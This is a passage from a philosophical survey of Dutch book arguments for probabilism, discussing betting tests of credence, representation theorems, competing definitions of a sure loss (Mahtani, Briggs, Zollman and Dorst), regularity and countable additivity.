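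In *Hallucination*, there are two offers of a bet on heads. If the coin has landed tails, both are real. If it has landed heads, one is real and the person hallucinates the other. Whenever she seems to receive an offer, she gives equal credence to four possibilities. For an even-money bet of £10 on heads, these have the following results:

| Possibility | Credence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tails, first offer | 1/4 | −£10 |
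| tails, second offer | 1/4 | −£10 |
| heads, real offer | 1/4 | £10 |
| heads, hallucinated offer | 1/4 | £0 |

The weighted total is −£2.50, so she should refuse even though her credence in heads is 0.5. She breaks even only if heads wins her £20 for every £10 she risks. Those are the fair odds for someone whose credence in heads is 1/3.

Bradley and Leitgeb were criticising an argument about the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She cannot remember an earlier awakening, and each time she has to say how confident she is of heads. Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that the answer must be 1/3, because only that credence protects her from a Dutch book. If she always gives heads 1/2, a bookmaker can sell her an even-money bet of £15 on tails before she goes to sleep and one of £10 on heads at each awakening. She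 loses £5 whichever way the coin lands. Bradley and Leitgeb reply that she can keep her credence of 1/2 and refuse the bets on waking, because the second of these is real only if the coin landed tails, in which case it loses. Philosophers disagree about what Beauty should believe, but *Hallucination* makes the same point about odds without relying on her case.

Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that credences justify betting at the matching odds only under certain conditions. One is that the size or existence of the bet must not depend on the outcome in a way the bettor cannot detect. They admit that it would be very peculiar to face a bet that did. Also, a different bet could still reveal the credences in their cases. For example, a passer-by could offer the person in *Forgery* an ordinary bet on the same toss. A defender of the betting test can accept all of this and say that credences set prices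 under suitable conditions.

### The same preferences from different credences

Even under suitable conditions, betting behaviour could not distinguish between two sets of credences that led to the same preferences about everything. Ramsey's method of measuring credences depends on a *representation theorem*, a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility by some probability function. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, observes that the standard theorems make strong assumptions about rationality, in particular that people maximise expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argues that without this assumption the same preferences also fit credences that violate the laws of probability.

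One way to construct such credences is to multiply every probability by 9 and add 1. Someone with probabilities of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain then has credences of 3.7 and 7.3. On this scale a contradiction gets 1 and a tautology gets 10, so additivity fails, because 3.7 and 7.3 sum to 11. Now suppose she subtracts 1 from each credence before she uses it as a weight. If she buys a one-dollar bet on rain for *q* dollars, the price is fair when

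2.7 × (1 − *q*) − 6.3 × *q* = 0

and so *q* is 0.3. The weights are always nine times the original probabilities, which multiplies the value of every option by nine and leaves their order unchanged. She therefore has the same preferences as a coherent person who maximises expected utility.

Hedden argued that incoherent people who follow the expected-utility rule may set coherent betting prices. Zynda allows the decision rule to vary as well, so we cannot infer a person's credences from her preferences until we know which rule she follows.

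Arguably, 9*p* + 1 is only a different scale for probability, as Fahrenheit is for temperature. This is less obvious if we square the probabilities instead. The woman's credences are then 0.09 in rain and 0.49 in no rain, with 0 for a contradiction and 1 for a tautology as usual. If she takes the square root of each credence before weighting outcomes, she will still treat 30 cents as the fair price of a one-dollar bet on rain. Her credences in rain and no rain sum to 0.58, which looks like serious incoherence, but none of her preferences reveal it.

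According to Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, Zynda's own response was to be less than fully realist about credences. On this view, we choose the probabilistic description because it is convenient. The woman's preferences do not make one description true and the other false, so betting does not miss any hidden incoherence. A realist will say that there is a fact about whether her credence is 0.3 or 0.09, and that betting cannot establish which it is. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* takes a position between these. It sets out when two such descriptions are different ways of saying the same thing, and argues that some descriptions determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

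### Fear, performance and medicine

Christensen sides with the realists. Maher had described probability and utility as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences", and Christensen objects that credences explain much besides preferences. A man becomes more frightened as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in his house. An athlete performs badly because she has little confidence that she will succeed. Patients who are confident that their medicine is effective often improve, and this effect does not depend on how they would bet on the medicine.

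Christensen argues that if a credence were only a disposition to have certain preferences, it would be a mystery why the disposition to bet that there is an intruder goes with the fear of one. The natural explanation is that the credence causes both. If so, it can still cause fear when something prevents it from affecting bets, and a person's bets are only one kind of evidence about what she believes. Hájek similarly compares defining credences by bets with behaviourism, the view that mental states are only dispositions to behave, and refers to his work with Lina Eriksson on what degrees of belief are.

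This is convincing about Joachim. If he is more hopeful about meeting an activist astrophysicist than about meeting an astrophysicist, and more surprised to learn that Sarah is not an activist astrophysicist than that she is not an astrophysicist, we have good reason to attribute the incoherent credences to him even though he never bets. But fear and hope are less help with Zynda's problem. If the man's fear is in proportion to a credence of 0.3, it is also in proportion to the square root of a credence of 0.09. To choose between these credences, we would need to know how credence affects fear, and we are no surer of that than of the decision rule.

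Both of the unusual scales preserve order, so switching to either one does not change which of two propositions someone is more confident of. Joachim has two propositions in the wrong order, so his incoherence is not an effect of how we assign numbers. By contrast, the woman with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 might be evenly divided, on a scale whose midpoint is 0.51.

### Agents who care only about money

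Christensen gives up the claim that credences always produce matching preferences and replaces it with a norm. In one version, an ideally rational person would rather win a prize if B is true than win it if A is true if and only if she is more confident of B than of A. Joachim cannot satisfy this norm while keeping consistent preferences. If he prefers the prize that depends on Sarah being both, he chooses the option that wins in fewer cases. If he prefers the other prize, his preferences do not match his credences. But the norm concerns only the order of a person's credences, so someone whose credences are squared probabilities can satisfy it.

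Betting odds are more demanding, so Christensen returns to the idea that a credence *sanctions* certain odds as fair, even if the person never bets. *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, his 1996 paper, limited this claim to cases where other things are equal. Maher replied that when other things are not equal, a losing set of odds may be the fault of those other things and not of the credences. Christensen's 2001 paper therefore considers a *simple agent*, who values only money and values every extra dollar equally. If such an agent has credence 2/3 in a proposition, a bet that wins $1 if it is true and loses $2 if it is false should seem fair to him, and so should the opposite bet at any stakes in the same ratio.

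By the Dutch book theorem, if a simple agent's credences are incoherent, there is a set of bets at the matching odds on which he is certain to lose money. Odds that allow this are defective for someone who cares only about money. His credences sanction each of these odds as fair, so they are defective too. Christensen's example is an agent with credence 1/3 in a proposition and 1/3 in its negation. These credences sanction selling a one-dollar bet on each for about 33 cents, so he receives about 67 cents and owes a dollar.

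Nobody is a simple agent, but Christensen doesn't think this matters. On his view, a simple agent's values make a flaw in the credences easy to see, and there is no reason to suppose that the same credences lack the flaw in someone who also values other things, such as friendship. Joachim's credences would justify a simple agent in making the two trades that lose at least £30, so they are defective in Joachim as well, even though his religion forbids those trades.

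Christensen's argument has two weak points. The first is the claim that credences sanction the matching odds. Hedden's objection to the credence rule also counts against this claim. By the expected-utility rule, each of the bets in Christensen's example is worth 50 cents. The second weak point is the step from single bets to the whole set. Christensen restricts this step to simple agents because one bet's payoff cannot change the value to them of another bet's payoff. But someone who follows Pruss's rule also values every dollar equally, and may still accept each of two bets while refusing the pair. To support the step, Christensen relies on a general intuition that a person's beliefs should fit together. He thinks people can share this intuition without having heard of additivity, but he admits that the step is open to dispute.

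Even if the argument succeeds in supporting the axioms, it doesn't show that betting behaviour reveals every violation of them. We have to know Joachim's credences before we can work out which bets they would justify, and we have to learn them from something other than his bets.

### A counterpart who does bet

Schwarz's argument about people with narrow desires applies to Joachim too. A counterpart who has the same credences but cares only about the money from the current transaction makes both trades and loses money.

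Schwarz sets out the assumptions behind this more carefully than most defenders of Dutch book arguments. The counterpart's credences in the propositions he bets on must be *stable*, meaning that neither an earlier bet nor the one on offer changes the price he thinks fair. This excludes the bet on not betting today, and Schwarz covers such cases with the principle that the same axioms should govern all credences. Schwarz also assumes that whether a person's beliefs are rational does not depend on what that person wants, so if the counterpart's credences are irrational, Joachim's are too.

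The remaining steps are meant to show that the counterpart's credences are irrational. His choices are irrational because they add up to a sure loss he could have avoided. Irrational choices must come from irrational beliefs, irrational desires or a failure to maximise expected utility. Schwarz stipulates that the counterpart does maximise expected utility, and thinks his desires are strange but not irrational, so his beliefs must be irrational.

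Schwarz has some doubts about the claim that the sure loss is irrational. The counterpart doesn't care about his total wealth, so it is not obvious why he should mind that his choices together guarantee a loss. The claim would be compelling if he cared about the combined outcome of his bets, but then Schwarz would have to explain why the counterpart accepts each one. The package principle is therefore still at issue, even though the bets are now made by an imaginary person.

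The counterpart argument assumes that Joachim could have exactly the same credences but quite different desires, so that one man bets and loses while the other stays at home. Anyone who accepts this, including a defender of the betting view, has already accepted that a person's credences can be incoherent without his bets showing it.

### Whether the fault lies in the credences alone

Vineberg rejects the inference from simple agents to everyone else. She argues that a simple agent's credences sanction bets only in combination with his preference for money, so the Dutch book exposes a fault in the combination. For all Christensen has shown, the same credences might be harmless in someone with other preferences. She adds that incoherence may even benefit a simple agent. If he is surrounded by "Czech bookies", who always offer him the winning side of the book, it helps him get money, which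 is all he wants.

The Czech bookmakers are the weaker part of this objection. As Vineberg acknowledges, Christensen is looking for a logical defect, and Armendt's reply about rewards for incoherence applies here too. Vineberg's point about combinations is more serious, and it also applies to Schwarz. He rules out the counterpart's desires and decision rule and concludes that the beliefs must be at fault, but two medicines can be harmful together without either being defective. The counterpart would avoid the loss if we made his credences coherent without changing his desires, but he might also avoid it if we kept his credences and made him care about his total wealth.

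Blaming the credences therefore requires a reason that does not come from the bets. There is one in Joachim's case, because he is more confident of a claim than of something it entails, and this looks wrong whatever he wants. It is harder to say what is wrong with credences of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation without mentioning what a person might do with them. Vineberg concludes that incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates options, provided her credences guide those evaluations as the argument assumes. She thinks we would need a further argument that rationality requires credences to have this role before we could condemn the credences of someone like Christensen's being without preferences, and she sees little reason to believe that it does.

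## What counts as a sure loss

A Dutch book loses money however things turn out, but philosophers disagree about which possibilities that has to cover. For the student who had to post odds on a formula, no bet on it is certain to lose if we count both its truth and its falsehood as possible, but any odds strictly between 0 and 1 give her opponent a certain profit if we count only the correct answer as possible.

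The fewer cases we include, the easier it is for a set of bets to lose in all of them, and the more people are bookable. The philosopher Anna Mahtani considers the extreme case in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*. If we included only the actual case, anybody with credence below 1 in any truth would be bookable, because she would sell a bet on it for less than she would have to pay out.

### Two doubters and four ranges of cases

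Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but someone who has not heard of it might have credence 0.8 in the theorem. By the credence rule, she will sell for 80 cents a bet that pays $1 if the theorem is true, and lose 20 cents. Another person has credence 0.9 that nothing is both red and green all over, and loses 10 cents in the same way. Whether these losses are sure depends on the range of cases:

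| The loss must occur in | Doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem | Doubt about red and green |
|---|---|---|
| every row of a truth table | no sure loss | no sure loss |
| every logically possible case | no sure loss | no sure loss |
| every metaphysically possible case | sure loss | sure loss |
| every case the person cannot rule out | no sure loss | probably a sure loss |

A truth table covers only words such as "not" and "or" that negate or join whole sentences, so it has a row on which "this scarf is red" is true and "something is red" is false. That combination is logically impossible, because logic also covers words such as "all" and "something". But logic does not fix the meanings of "red", "green" or "plus", so it leaves open cases in which each doubter wins her bet. Doubting the related claim "if these axioms are true, Fermat's theorem is true" would guarantee a loss, because mathematicians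 derive the theorem from the axioms, which makes the claim a truth of logic.

A metaphysically possible case is a way the world could really have been. Most philosophers think that mathematical truths hold in all such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the claim about red and green as another necessary truth. Both doubters then face a sure loss. But so does a reader who has never heard that George Orwell was Eric Blair's pen-name. The two names refer to one man, who could not have failed to be himself, so Orwell is Blair in every possible case in which he exists. As Mahtani points out, we would not ordinarily call someone irrational for doubting this.

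Mahtani adapts an idea of David Chalmers's to suggest one way to protect this reader. In some possible worlds, a man called Eric Blair never writes anything and somebody else publishes *Animal Farm* as "George Orwell". If we learned that our own world was like this, we should conclude that Orwell was not Blair. We could therefore settle each bet by what an ideal reasoner would believe, supposing that the world in question is the actual one. The reader would then win her bet in some worlds. The other two doubters would presumably still lose in all of them, since an ideal reasoner would be certain of the theorem and of the claim about colours whatever she supposed.

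Another option is to count a loss as sure if it occurs in every case that the person herself cannot rule out. Someone who has not heard of Wiles's proof cannot rule out that the theorem is false, so her loss is not sure. The other doubter could probably rule out a surface that is red and green all over with a moment's thought. These verdicts seem right, but they depend on what it takes to rule something out. If a person can rule out whatever she could refute with unlimited time and skill, the first doubter does face a sure loss. If she can rule out only what she has already refuted, the second doubter may not face one, because she has never thought about colours. The Encyclopedia's entry also raises the question of whether the person must be able to foresee the loss herself, or whether it is enough that someone else can.

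Each of these ranges has its own version of the Dutch book theorem, so the theorem doesn't help us choose a range. The theorem and its converse both hold if a tautology is defined as a proposition that is true in every case in the range, and two propositions are defined as incompatible when no case makes both true. But if the axioms require credence 1 only in truths of logic, while a loss counts as sure when it occurs in every metaphysically possible case, both doubters could obey the axioms and still be bookable.

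### Betting on one's own credences

In the usual story, the bookmaker knows only a person's credences. He can ignore cases in which her credences are different, which suggests that a bet counts as a sure loss if she loses in every case where she has her actual credences. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, argues that this makes too many people vulnerable to a Dutch book.

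Mahtani gives the example of Charlotte, who has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only credence 0.8 that her credence in this is exactly 0.75. She will therefore sell a bet for 80p that pays £1 if her credence is exactly 0.75. She loses 20p in every case in which she has her actual credences, and the bookmaker can work this out from a list of her credences. But a coherent person may be unsure what her blood group is or whether she is in love, and Mahtani sees no reason why she must be certain of her own credences.

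A more famous example is the *Reflection* principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It says that a person's credence in a proposition, on the supposition that she will later have credence *r* in it, should be *r*. It implies that her credence now should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, and Mahtani's story about Delia shows how the book works.

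At the start of an evening, Delia has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She gives credence 0.2 to the possibility that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and irrationally confident of this, with a credence of 0.9. Even on the supposition that this will happen, her credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.7. A bookmaker can offer her three bets that match these credences:

1. She pays 4p now and receives 20p if her credence at ten is 0.9.
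2. She receives 70p and owes £1 if kebabs are healthy, but the bet is off unless her credence at ten is 0.9.
3. If her credence at ten is 0.9, she then pays 90p for a bet that returns £1 if kebabs are healthy.

If she stays sober, she loses 4p on the first bet and the others do not take effect. If she ends up with credence 0.9, she gains 16p on the first bet. The return on the third bet cancels anything she owes on the second, but she paid 90p for the third and received 70p for the second. She therefore loses 20p on those two bets and 4p overall.

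Delia seems sensible. To satisfy Reflection, she would have to treat the prospect of being drunk and overconfident as evidence that kebabs are healthy. Many philosophers concluded from cases like hers that something was wrong with the betting argument. But a similar argument supports a popular rule for updating credences on new evidence, and some of these philosophers wanted to keep that argument. So they narrowed the definition of a Dutch book to require a loss in more cases.

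### A loss in every world

Briggs proposed in *Distorted Reflection* (2009) that bets reveal incoherence only if they lose in every possible world, including worlds in which the person has different credences and would refuse them. Charlotte's bet does not meet this condition, because in some worlds her credence about London is not 0.75 and she keeps the 80p. The person with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 buys two bets that do meet it, since together they lose two cents whatever anyone believes.

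If Delia stays sober, she holds only the first two bets. In a world where her credence at ten is 0.9, she would gain 16p on the first bet and, if kebabs were unhealthy, keep 70p on the second. Since she would be 86p ahead in at least one world, her bets do not reveal incoherence.

Briggs describes people like Delia as *self-doubting*. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation has beliefs that cannot all be true, but someone who only believes that she holds two such beliefs may be right, since people do contradict themselves. Similarly, Delia suspects that she will respond badly to her evidence, and there are worlds in which she does. Briggs still thinks that a person should satisfy Reflection if she is certain that her future evidence will be true and that she will respond to it correctly.

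Briggs's test includes only worlds in which the person's evidence is true. Without this restriction, the betting argument for the updating rule would also fail. In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Mahtani objects that the restriction makes some self-doubting people count as incoherent. Suppose that Delia will know at ten whether her credence is 0.9, perhaps because somebody offers her a bet and she notices how she responds. Her credence is then part of her evidence, so it is the same in every world the test includes, and her bets lose 4p in all of them. The test now counts her as incoherent, although the only change is that she will know her own credence.

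Mahtani reports that Briggs accepted this result in correspondence, arguing that a coherent person must know for certain that she will update correctly. Mahtani replies with the case of a spectator at a chess match. A master tells her that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She knows the rules, works quickly through the possibilities and correctly identifies the player, but is not quite sure of her answer. It seems harsh to call her incoherent. *Distorted Reflection* acknowledges that it is hard to be perfectly confident in one's future updating, so on Briggs's answer very few people would be coherent.

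### A loss under every interpretation

Mahtani's own test comes from logic. Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if some interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. "All pencils are fish" is consistent, because "pencils" could have meant cats and "fish" could have meant mammals. "All pencils are fish" and "some pencil is not a fish" are inconsistent, because no meaning of the nouns makes both true. On Mahtani's proposal, the incoherent people are exactly those who would regard some set of bets as fair even though it loses money however we interpret the sentences involved. A bookmaker who knew her credence in each sentence could find such a set while understanding only words like "not", "and" and "all".

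The bookie can still exploit the person with credences of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation, because exactly one of her two bets pays, whatever the claim means. Mahtani holds that everyone who violates the probability axioms fails her test in this way.

Charlotte passes because she keeps her 80p if we reinterpret "credence" to mean half-credence. Someone with credence 0.75 in a claim has a half-credence of 0.375 in it, so the sentence "Charlotte's credence is 0.75" is false under this reinterpretation.

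Delia passes Mahtani's test for a similar reason. The bookmaker can see at ten whether the number beside the sentence about kebabs is 0.9, and offer the third bet accordingly. But the second bet depends on whether the sentence "Delia's credence at ten is 0.9" is true, and he does not know what that sentence means. Under some interpretations the second bet is off while the third is on. If the sentence about kebabs is also true, she loses 4p on the first bet, gains 10p on the third and finishes 6p ahead. The result is the same if Delia will know her own credence, so the test avoids the objection to Briggs's.

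### Incoherence that depends on meaning

Joel Pust has replied that Mahtani's test does not support some highly plausible requirements of coherence. If he is right, people can pass the test even though their credences are incoherent in a wider sense than violating the probability axioms.

Suppose a man has credence 0.7 that a scarf is red all over and credence 0.7 that it is green all over. He will pay $1.40 for a pair of one-dollar bets, one on each claim. At most one can pay out, so he will lose at least 40 cents. But if a loss is sure only when it would occur whatever words like "green" meant, his loss is not sure, because if "green" meant "soft", both bets could pay out and he would gain 60 cents. He therefore passes this test for coherence, even though he knows what "green" means.

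The woman wondering about the stranger's height raises the same problem. By the credence rule, she will buy a one-dollar bet on "over six feet" for 50 cents and sell one on "over five feet" for 45 cents, so she loses at least five cents whatever his height. But if "five" meant seven and the stranger were six and a half feet tall, she would collect a dollar and owe nothing.

Mahtani's defenders have a partial answer. The woman presumably also has credence 1 in the sentence "if he is over six feet tall, he is over five feet tall". The bookmaker can sell her a one-dollar bet on that sentence for a dollar, bringing her total outlay to $1.05. Even if "five" means seven, the three bets together never return more than $1, because the new bet loses whenever the first wins and the second does not. Similarly, the man with the scarf fails the test if he is certain that nothing is both red and green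 all over.

This answer works only for people who are already certain of the connecting sentence, and Mahtani's test doesn't require that certainty. Someone with credence 0.9 that nothing is both red and green all over passes, as does someone with credence 0.8 in Fermat's Last Theorem, even though the first could become certain just by thinking about what she means, while the second would need a very long proof. The test also gives no grounds for criticising people who are wildly wrong about their own minds. Charlotte would pass even if she were certain that her credence about London was 0.1. Mahtani concedes that it is tempting to expect some fit between a coherent person's credences and what she thinks they are.

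### People who do not know their own credences

Charlotte's ignorance of her own credences did not affect how she bet. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) examine cases where such ignorance does affect betting. They describe two people who today have credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it lands heads, each will learn this and be certain of heads tomorrow. If it lands tails, each will stay at 0.5. Their expected credence in heads tomorrow is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, so they both violate Reflection.

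A bookmaker who sees their prices can exploit this. Today he pays each person 50 cents for a bet that pays him a dollar if the coin lands heads. If her price tomorrow is a dollar, he just collects his winnings. If it is still 50 cents, the coin must have landed tails, so he sells her two of the same bets, now worthless, for 50 cents each. She loses 50 cents either way.

Each person could avoid the loss by inferring, as the bookmaker does, that if she is still unsure, the coin landed tails. They fail to do so for different reasons. The *unstable* person is certain today that if the coin lands heads, she will learn of it, but if she is unsure tomorrow, she will think it quite possible that it landed heads without her learning of it. The *non-introspective* person still believes that heads would make her certain, but does not realise that she is uncertain. When she notices that she is about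 to post a price of 50 cents, she can work out that the coin landed tails and change her price. She then avoids the loss, but she also stops violating Reflection as soon as she acts.

Zollman and Dorst then consider a bookmaker who has to fix his offers for both days in advance, so that he cannot learn anything from her prices. The unstable person still accepts two bets that lose in every case:

| | Heads, and she learns it | Heads, but she does not learn it | Tails |
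|---|---|---|---|
| Bet offered today | −$1 | −$100 | $2 |
| Bet offered tomorrow | $0 | $7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today she gives credence 0 to the middle case, so the first bet has an expected value of 50 cents. If she is unsure tomorrow, she will give that case credence 0.5, and the second bet will have an expected value of $2. No bookmaker with fixed offers can do this to the non-introspective person. Tomorrow she will either have the same credences as today or be certain of the truth, so she expects her later self to make any decision at least as well as she would make it now.

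Whether the non-introspective person is bookable therefore depends on what the bookmaker may find out during the betting. Zollman and Dorst's general principle is that a loss is sure only if the person could know of it from her own perspective, and that the bookmaker should share any limits we do not want to count as irrational. If someone cannot solve very hard computational problems, we should not fault her just because a bookmaker who can solve them takes her money. The principle would also excuse the person who doubts Fermat's Last Theorem, if we count her lack of mathematical skill as one of these limits.

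Zollman and Dorst think that people can remain ignorant of their own credences only if their actions do not reliably reveal them. Random errors in betting could have this effect, but a strict definition of a sure loss would then be far too lenient. Someone with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails would lose money on average, but she would sometimes refuse a bet by mistake, so no set of offers could guarantee a loss. Zollman and Dorst suggest asking what her underlying credences would commit her to without the errors, but they leave open how much the bookmaker should then know about those credences.

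### Wrongful convictions and missed ones

These are the results for the main cases if everyone prices bets by the credence rule and Briggs's worlds are the metaphysically possible ones:

| Person | Loss in every case she cannot rule out | Briggs's test | Mahtani's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| has credences of 0.51 and 0.51 | incoherent | incoherent | incoherent |
| doubts that nothing is red and green all over | probably incoherent | incoherent | coherent |
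| doubts Fermat's Last Theorem | coherent | incoherent | coherent |
| doubts that Orwell is Blair | coherent | incoherent | coherent |
| Charlotte | coherent | coherent | coherent |
| Delia | incoherent | coherent, unless she will know her credence at ten | coherent |

Only the first two people seem to have made a mistake that they could correct just by thinking, and none of the tests picks out exactly those two. Mahtani's test doesn't class any reasonable person in the table as incoherent, but it misses the doubt about colours. The other two tests detect that doubt but also class at least one reasonable person as incoherent. Which error matters more depends on the purpose of the test. Mahtani's is better for proving that someone is incoherent, because a reasonable person is unlikely to fail it, but passing it is weak evidence of coherence.

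Mahtani now draws the more sceptical conclusion that Dutch book arguments cannot justify any principle of rationality. In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, she argues that we cannot combine all the readings of "sure loss", since nearly everyone is bookable on some reading and nobody is bookable on all of them. Choosing a reading because it condemns the right people begs the question against anyone who disagrees about who they are.

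That seems too strong for the simplest cases. A person with credences of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation avoids a sure loss only if we include a case where both her bets pay, which requires the claim and its negation to both be true. Few people will accept that just to avoid calling her incoherent. This reply still assumes some logic, though. Brian Weatherson has defended probability axioms based on intuitionistic logic, which does not count "A or not A" as a tautology. If a bet pays only when somebody has proved the proposition, a person with credences of 0.49 in a claim and 0.49 in its negation can sell both bets for a total of 98 cents and may never have to pay out.

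Mahtani's objection is much stronger when applied to the people in the middle of the table. We include or exclude a case in which something is red and green all over because we already have a view about whether it is reasonable to take that possibility seriously. Whether these people face a sure loss depends on that choice, so it is no evidence for the view.

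## Conditions that a finite sure loss does not enforce

If a person's credences obey the three axioms and she prices bets by the credence rule, the converse theorem shows that no finite Dutch book can be made against her. Yet she may be certain that something possible won't happen, or expect an infinite lottery to have a winner while giving each ticket zero credence of winning. She may ignore a chance that she knows, or plan to respond to evidence in a way that conflicts with her present opinions. Philosophers have proposed a further condition of coherence, beyond the axioms, for each of these faults, if they are faults, and have altered the Dutch book so that it can be made against people who violate the condition.

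### Credence 0 in something possible

*Regularity* requires a credence above 0 in everything possible. Suppose a woman has credence 0 that her train will be cancelled and credence 1 that it won't. She satisfies the axioms. By the credence rule, she may sell for $0 a bet that pays the buyer $1 if the train is cancelled. She then loses $1 if it is cancelled and gains nothing if it runs.

Negri (2018), in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*, calls a set of bets a *weak Dutch book* if it never makes the person money and loses money in at least one case. The idea comes from Abner Shimony, who in 1955 asked whether someone could accept bets on which she "can at best lose nothing" and might lose something. According to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), Shimony called freedom from such bets coherence, Kemeny called it strict fairness, and the usual name became *strict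 coherence*.

Kemeny showed that credences satisfying the axioms avoid weak Dutch books if and only if they are also regular. The woman's bet on the train shows that regularity is necessary. It is also sufficient, because bets at a coherent person's fair prices have a total expected value of zero. If a finite set of these bets could lose money but never make any, a person with regular credences would give positive credence to a losing case, so the set's expected value would be negative.

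A bookmaker can't force a weak book on anyone. When a book guarantees a loss, he can give up part of his profit to make each bet strictly attractive, as when he charged the person with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 only 50.5 cents a bet. But if he offers the woman a cent for the bet on her train, the credence rule requires her to sell, and she then gains a cent if the train runs. To remove that chance of gain, he must set the price at exactly zero, and Pettigrew's version of the rule lets her refuse at that price.

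A more basic difficulty is that the woman with the train can dismiss her loss as something that won't happen, since she loses only in a case to which she gives no credence. The person with credences of 0.51 and 0.51 can't do this, because she loses in every case. To convince the woman with the train that the sale is foolish, we would have to convince her that a cancellation deserves some credence, which is the point in dispute.

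Supporters of regularity also argue for it without appealing to bets. If the woman revises her credences by the standard rule, conditionalization, no evidence can raise a credence of 0, so even an announcement at the station couldn't change her mind, which is a serious kind of dogmatism. But the same rule makes her certain of whatever she learns. Once she has seen the train arrive, her credence that it was cancelled is 0, although it could have been. She therefore violates regularity whenever she learns something that might have been false, unless regularity is limited to possibilities that her evidence leaves open.

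In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek distinguishes a logical and a metaphysical version of regularity and argues that strict coherence is untenable. The logical version would forbid certainty that nothing is both red and green all over, because logic alone does not rule out such an object. The metaphysical version permits this certainty, but both have trouble when there are infinitely many cases.

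Suppose someone will toss a fair coin forever. A woman who matches her credences to the chances has credence 1/1,024 that the first ten tosses will all land heads. Each further toss halves this credence, so her credence that every toss will land heads must be smaller than any positive number, which makes it 0. But endless heads is still possible. If she gives it credence 0.001 for the sake of regularity, she is more confident of endless heads than of ten heads in a row, since 1/1,024 is about 0.00098. A bookmaker can then sell her a $1,000 bet on endless heads for a dollar and buy from her a $1,000 bet on ten heads for 98 cents. She loses at least two cents whatever happens, so avoiding a weak Dutch book has exposed her to an ordinary one.

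Some defenders of regularity reply that her credence could be an infinitesimal, a number above 0 but smaller than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This works mathematically, but nobody can pay an infinitesimal fraction of a cent, so she would price a bet on endless heads the same way as someone with credence 0. Even if regularity is a condition of coherence, bets for money couldn't show whether she meets it.

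### A fair lottery with infinitely many tickets

Finite additivity applies to any two mutually exclusive propositions and, by repetition, to any finite number of them. *Countable additivity* extends it to an infinite list. If no two propositions on the list can both be true, the credence that one of them is true must equal the sum of the credences in each.

A lottery has one ticket for every whole number from 1 upwards, and exactly one ticket will win. A man thinks no ticket is likelier to win than any other. He can't give them all the same positive credence, because enough of them would then add up to more than 1, so he gives each ticket credence 0, while having credence 1 that some ticket will win. His credences satisfy finite additivity, since his credence that the winner is in any given finite set of tickets is also 0, but they violate countable additivity, because infinitely many zeros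 don't add up to 1.

The credence rule permits him to sell a one-dollar bet on any ticket for nothing. A bookmaker who takes bets on the first million tickets has only a weak Dutch book, because the man loses a dollar if the winner is among them and otherwise breaks even. If the bookmaker takes a bet on every ticket, exactly one bet pays, so the man is certain to lose a dollar.

Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general form of the argument. If someone's credence that one of a list of mutually exclusive cases is true exceeds the sum of her credences in the individual cases, she can buy a bet on the whole list and sell a bet on each case. The payouts cancel, and she loses the difference.

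Unlike the weak book against the woman with the train, this one works even if people are required to accept a bet only when it is strictly favourable. The bookmaker can pay half a cent for the bet on ticket 1, a quarter of a cent for the bet on ticket 2, and so on. The credence rule now requires the man to make every sale, so he collects one cent in all and owes a dollar.

The problem also arises without credences of 0. Another man might have credence 1/4 in ticket 1, 1/8 in ticket 2, 1/16 in ticket 3 and so on, and still be certain that some ticket will win. His credences can satisfy regularity along with the axioms, so no finite set of bets shows him to be incoherent, however weak the standard. But his credences in the tickets sum to only 1/2, so if he sells a one-dollar bet on every ticket, he takes in 50 cents and must pay out a dollar.

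### Why de Finetti rejected countable additivity

De Finetti thought the first man's credences perfectly reasonable. *Beyond Finite Additivity* reports his argument that we may spread our credence evenly over a finite number of cases, or over the points of an interval, and should be free to do the same over an infinite list. Countable additivity rules this out. Credences that sum to 1 over the tickets must give nearly all of that total to a finite number of them. With credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven tickets already have more than 99 per cent. De Finetti found it strange that a formal axiom would require such a definite opinion about the winner, "instead of being neutral with respect to the evaluations".

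But he also defined coherence as freedom from Dutch books. He can keep that definition without requiring countable additivity only if books of infinitely many bets don't count. One reason to exclude them is that nobody could place and settle infinitely many bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the loss as purely theoretical, and gives this as a further reason to read the argument as Jeffrey did, as evidence of an inconsistency rather than a warning about money. But an even spread of credence over the tickets doesn't look inconsistent. Leonard Savage, who built the best-known theory of credence and preference after Ramsey's, also refused to require countable additivity.

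In 1983 Teddy Seidenfeld and Mark Schervish argued that de Finetti and Savage could not have everything they wanted. They set out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The betting argument, or more generally a theory of rational preference, fixes the standard of coherence.
2. Credences that satisfy only finite additivity can be coherent.
3. A rational person's preferences need not include any prize whose value to her is the same however things turn out.

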